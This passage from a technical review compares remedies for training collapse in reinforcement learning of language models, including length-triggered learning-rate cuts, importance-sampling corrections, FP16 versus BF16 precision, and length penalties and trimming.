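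The effect is strongest at the start of training, when every stored weight is exactly a BF16 value, so it may be weaker when the learning rate is cut at step 204. Nazemi and colleagues did not test learning rates below 10⁻⁶. Their remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds each weight up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. On average, even small updates then change the weights in use.

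### Whether the schedule needs length

The factor of 1.8 comes from two models. The best argument for it is that a period of 204 worked for the 4B model but not for the 8B model, whose surge came earlier. In both models, the period that failed was about 2.27 times the step of the surge, as one would expect if the timing of the surge determines how late the first cut can come.

But a fixed period could have worked too. For both the 4B and 8B models, any value from 125 to 160 lies between periods that worked, so choosing 140 without looking at response length would probably have stabilised both runs. The trials therefore show that cutting the learning rate early enough helps, but not that length has to trigger the cut. A proper test would compare the length rule with a single fixed period on models whose surges come at very different steps, say 50 and 500.

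Other researchers have prevented collapse with a learning-rate schedule fixed in advance. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter base models, with 64 responses per update step in their main set-up. Constant learning rates led to immediate collapse with every training method they tried. A cosine schedule, in which the rate rises over the first tenth of training and then falls smoothly to 15 per cent of its peak, prevented this.

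Because the collapse was immediate, the gentle start may have mattered more than the later decay. Even with the schedule, training with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of the full weights, still collapsed when those matrices were larger. A cosine schedule also requires the engineer to know the length of the run in advance, which is why Zhang and colleagues object to preset schedules. The main practical advantage of a trigger is that it doesn't require this.

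Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separately tested the length-based schedule in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*. They generated rollouts with 8-bit numbers, which makes the mismatch much larger, and trained Qwen3-4B with a period of 234 and Qwen3-1.7B with a period of 249. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 1.2 and 1.4 points higher, respectively, than with plain GRPO, but both runs later collapsed or degraded sharply. Lowering the learning rate can therefore be insufficient when the mismatch is large from the start.

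It is also hard to tell whether a learning-rate schedule has prevented a collapse or only postponed it. Adam's updates are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the sum of the rates over all steps indicates how far the weights could have moved. The 4B baseline collapsed after 300 steps at the full rate. A schedule with a period of 250 reaches the same total at step 350, one with a period of 204 at step 396, and one with a period of 125 at about step 1,156. A run on that last schedule that is still healthy at step 500 has done the equivalent of only 234 full-rate steps, so its survival is weak evidence that the schedule prevents collapse.

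The learning rate also matters less in some set-ups. Tang and colleagues tried rates of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ on their 104-billion-parameter model and got similar rewards and response lengths.

### Importance-sampling corrections

Instead of taking smaller steps, the training code can correct each update for the mismatch. A token-level correction multiplies each token's contribution by its importance ratio $w_t$ between the training and generation software. There are two common ways to keep large ratios from making the gradient noisy, both with a cap $C$:

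$$w_t^{\text{truncated}} = \min(w_t, C), \qquad w_t^{\text{masked}} = \begin{cases} w_t & \text{if } w_t \le C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a cap of 2, truncation gives a token with a ratio of 4 a weight of 2, while masking gives it a weight of 0. Both methods weight tokens with ratios of 0.9 and 1.5 by those ratios.

A whole-response correction multiplies these ratios together, so it is sensitive to length. If the ratios in a response average 1.0005, their product is about 1.6 after 1,000 tokens and 5.8 after 3,500. A cap of 2 would not affect the 1,000-token response, but truncation would cut the weight of the 3,500-token response by two-thirds, and masking would discard it. After a length surge, a whole-response mask can remove many of the longest responses from training even if the engineer set no length limit.

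Two studies differ on which correction prevents collapse. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-4B-Base, only token-level truncation did. Most of the other corrections prolonged training and then failed more completely than the baseline. Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 problems that it could already solve between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so a sound method should approach perfect training accuracy. In BF16, runs with token-level truncation reached 82 per cent with one training library and 88 per cent with another before collapsing. Training with whole-response masking was stable but slow, and accuracy peaked at 95 per cent.

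The studies differ in the starting model, the cap (2 or 3) and the number of updates per batch (one or four), and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Token-level masking did not keep either of Liang and colleagues' models stable, which adds to the doubts about that method. None of these corrections is dependable enough to use without further monitoring.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the corrections with their learning-rate schedule. Training with token-level masking alone collapsed. Adding the schedule made it stable, but training was equally stable with the schedule alone, so masking may have added nothing. Training with token-level truncation was stable without the schedule, and adding the schedule raised validation accuracy and reduced the spikes in mismatch. An engineer who already uses truncation may therefore benefit from lowering the learning rate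 too.

The usual implementations compute the ratios with an extra forward pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate takes about 25 per cent of the training compute. The correction also improves the model as run by the training software, but users get the model as run by the generation software, so they may not get all of the improvement if the two programs differ enough.

### Rejecting harmful updates

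Liang and colleagues address that problem by testing each update before keeping it. Their method loads the new weights into the generation software, samples responses to a set of validation prompts, and computes:

$$\hat{T} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\rho_i A_i\right]$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the geometric mean of its token ratios. A clearly negative value means that the training software gives relatively higher probability to the good responses than the generation software does, so the improvement may exist only in training. When this happens, the method restores the previous weights and optimiser state.

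Combined with token-level truncation, this method kept both models stable under 8-bit generation and raised average accuracy over plain GRPO by 2.3 points for the 4B model and 3.1 points for the 1.7B model. A control run that rejected updates at random still collapsed, even though it discarded 67 per cent of them, compared with 53.5 per cent for the real test over the same period. This is good evidence that it matters which updates are rejected, and that training less is not enough to prevent collapse. However, the method adds a lot of overhead, because every step needs validation rollouts and a saved copy of the weights. When the test was too strict, it rejected nearly every update after about step 280 and the model stopped improving.

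A filter that takes less compute works on individual tokens, regardless of the source of the mismatch. YSS and colleagues estimate from the gradient whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. For example, reinforcing an unlikely token or penalising a likely one raises entropy. Dropping the updates with the largest predicted increases prevented collapse in all four combinations of model and dataset they tested.

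Also dropping updates that strongly lowered entropy made every run collapse sooner than the baseline, so the filter's benefit did not come from training on fewer tokens. Gemma3-4B, for example, collapsed at about step 250 instead of 500 on one mathematics dataset. The filter needs a threshold, which was 0.1 or 0.2 in these experiments. It suits runs in which entropy is rising, but could worsen a run whose entropy is already falling towards zero.

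### The dispute over FP16

Changing the number format is the simplest way to reduce the mismatch. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision and three fewer for range, so the next number after 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16. Qi and colleagues argue that BF16's coarse rounding is the root cause of the mismatch and that FP16 virtually eliminates it. On their 1,460 problems, FP16 runs reached 99 per cent training accuracy without special correction. FP16 also stayed stable in a LoRA run where BF16 collapsed after roughly 600 steps, and with a Llama-based model where BF16 became unstable after about 150 steps.

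Zhang and colleagues also switched to FP16, and training collapsed much as it had in BF16. Their schedule then stabilised the FP16 run with the same period as before. They conclude that the instability is a problem of optimisation and not only of precision. Their result shows that switching to FP16 does not always prevent collapse, but it comes from one set-up, whereas Qi and colleagues tested FP16 on a wide range of models and algorithms.

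Both results could be right if FP16 reduces the initial mismatch without stopping its growth. If the mismatch grew by 3 per cent per step, as in the earlier illustration of compounding errors, starting at 1/24 of the level would delay a collapse by only about 108 steps. If the mismatch does not compound, the lower level might prevent a collapse permanently. This is speculation, since neither study measured the growth rate in both formats on the same model.

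BF16 seems to be harmful mainly in combination with particular software. Nazemi and colleagues trained on Qi and colleagues' problems and saw the BF16 collapse only when vLLM, the generation software, used optimisations from the TorchInductor compiler. Switching these off prevented the collapse and slowed each step by less than 2 per cent. The result held for two small models and for vLLM versions 0.12 to 0.17, but they did not test later versions. Ke and colleagues also stabilised BF16 training by changing where the software rounds numbers.

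In a smaller comparison on Qwen3-4B, *Relax* (2026) reports that FP16 reduced the average difference in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016. Reward rose sooner with FP16, but both formats ended at about the same level and neither run collapsed. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that FP16 made entropy rise instead of fall for Qwen3-8B, though only together with a separate rounding fix, so the format may not account for the whole change.

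FP16's main drawback is its narrow range. Training code multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients do not round to zero, but it has to skip the update if any gradient then exceeds the format's maximum of about 65,000. In preliminary runs with a 397-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks, Nazemi and colleagues saw frequent overflows even with a small factor, and each one wasted a batch of rollouts. For a small or medium-sized model, it makes sense to try switching off the compiler optimisations before trying FP16, while logging the mismatch per token. In Nazemi and colleagues' runs, FP16 also produced shorter responses than BF16 early in training, so a length alarm needs a new baseline after a switch to FP16.

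### Limiting length directly

The theoretical limit on the gradient error grows with response length, which makes it tempting to shorten the responses themselves. The bluntest way is a lower token limit. Li and colleagues compared several methods after 800 training steps:

| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without length control | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
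| Truncation at 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Truncation at 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Additive penalty on correct answers | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

Truncation lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points on the hard AIME problems and by almost nothing on MATH-500. The additive penalty, shown here at the stronger of two settings, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 but had little effect on AIME. This is likely because all rollouts on an easy problem are often correct, which leaves length alone to determine their advantages. An engineer who adds a length penalty should track accuracy on easy and hard problems separately, because either can fall while the other holds.

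The multiplicative version divides the task reward $R$ by a factor that grows with length:

$$R' = \frac{R}{1+\alpha L/\bar{L}}$$

$L$ is the response's length, $\bar{L}$ is the average length for its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a correct response of average length receives a reward of 0.67, and one twice as long receives 0.5. In Li and colleagues' test, training collapsed with an additive penalty modelled on the one used for the Kimi k1.5 reasoning model. Multiplying the reward by the penalty does not help when every response in a group is correct, because length still determines the advantages.

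### Trimming only the outliers

Wu and colleagues truncate only extremely long responses, and only for prompts that the model solved in every rollout. The cutoff is the group's mean length plus three standard deviations. If 31 correct responses take 1,000 tokens each and another takes 5,000, the cutoff is about 3,200 tokens. Truncating the long response usually removes its answer, in which case regrading gives it a zero. Its advantage is then −5.6, while the other 31 get +0.18 each.

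The method trimmed fewer than 0.5 per cent of responses. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy rose from 30.0 to 52.2 per cent, and its average response length fell from 15,498 to 5,151 tokens. A run without trimming reached 51.5 per cent with 6,879 tokens, so most of both changes came from the rest of the training recipe. Trimming shortened responses by about a further quarter without lowering accuracy.

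Trimming can make training less stable. Entropy fell rapidly even though trimming affected so few responses, and Wu and colleagues had to add a KL penalty on selected tokens to slow the fall. Cutoffs of one or two standard deviations led to collapse. The method also needs large groups. They used 32 rollouts per prompt, but in a group of 10 or fewer no response can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so nothing would be trimmed.

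Li et al. and Wu et al. aimed to save tokens, and their results show that training can shorten responses without losing accuracy. They did not apply their methods to a run heading for collapse after a surge in response length, so whether shortening responses prevents collapse is untested.

### Retraining on shortened answers

Tang and colleagues dealt with long responses in Ring-Zero by starting again from the base model. They sampled several responses to each problem from the model at the end of the first stage and kept the shortest correct one. They then had the model remove any parts of that response it identified as redundant. They fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened responses for three passes, then continued reinforcement learning without the KL penalty.

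| Stage | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of reinforcement learning | 84.2% | 66.2% |
| After fine-tuning on shortened answers | 88.1% | 71.2% |
| Second stage of reinforcement learning | 92.5% | 78.1% |

The reset reduced the mismatch and also raised accuracy. It is the most thorough remedy here because it replaces the weights that may have caused the trouble. It also takes the most work, because it requires sampling and filtering a whole dataset, fine-tuning the model in a separate run and restarting the optimiser. The new dataset leaves out problems that the model never solves, so it under-represents the hardest material.

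Tang and colleagues planned the reset as a stage of training rather than an emergency measure. Engineers who want the option of a reset should save checkpoints often, because a model that has already collapsed can't produce enough correct answers to learn from.

### Keeping a working signal

Any method that holds length down also stops length from working as a warning. If a penalty keeps responses near 1,200 tokens, a change in the weights that would otherwise have tripled their length may no longer show up in the average. Lowering the learning rate may have the same effect, so a flat length curve afterward is weak evidence that the run is safe.

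Before adding any length control, the engineer should set up alarms on entropy and per-token mismatch, and schedule frequent evaluations on held-out problems. If the control is a token limit or trimming, response lengths measured without it are still informative. A length penalty in the reward changes what the model writes whatever the token limit, so changing the logging will not recover the original signal.
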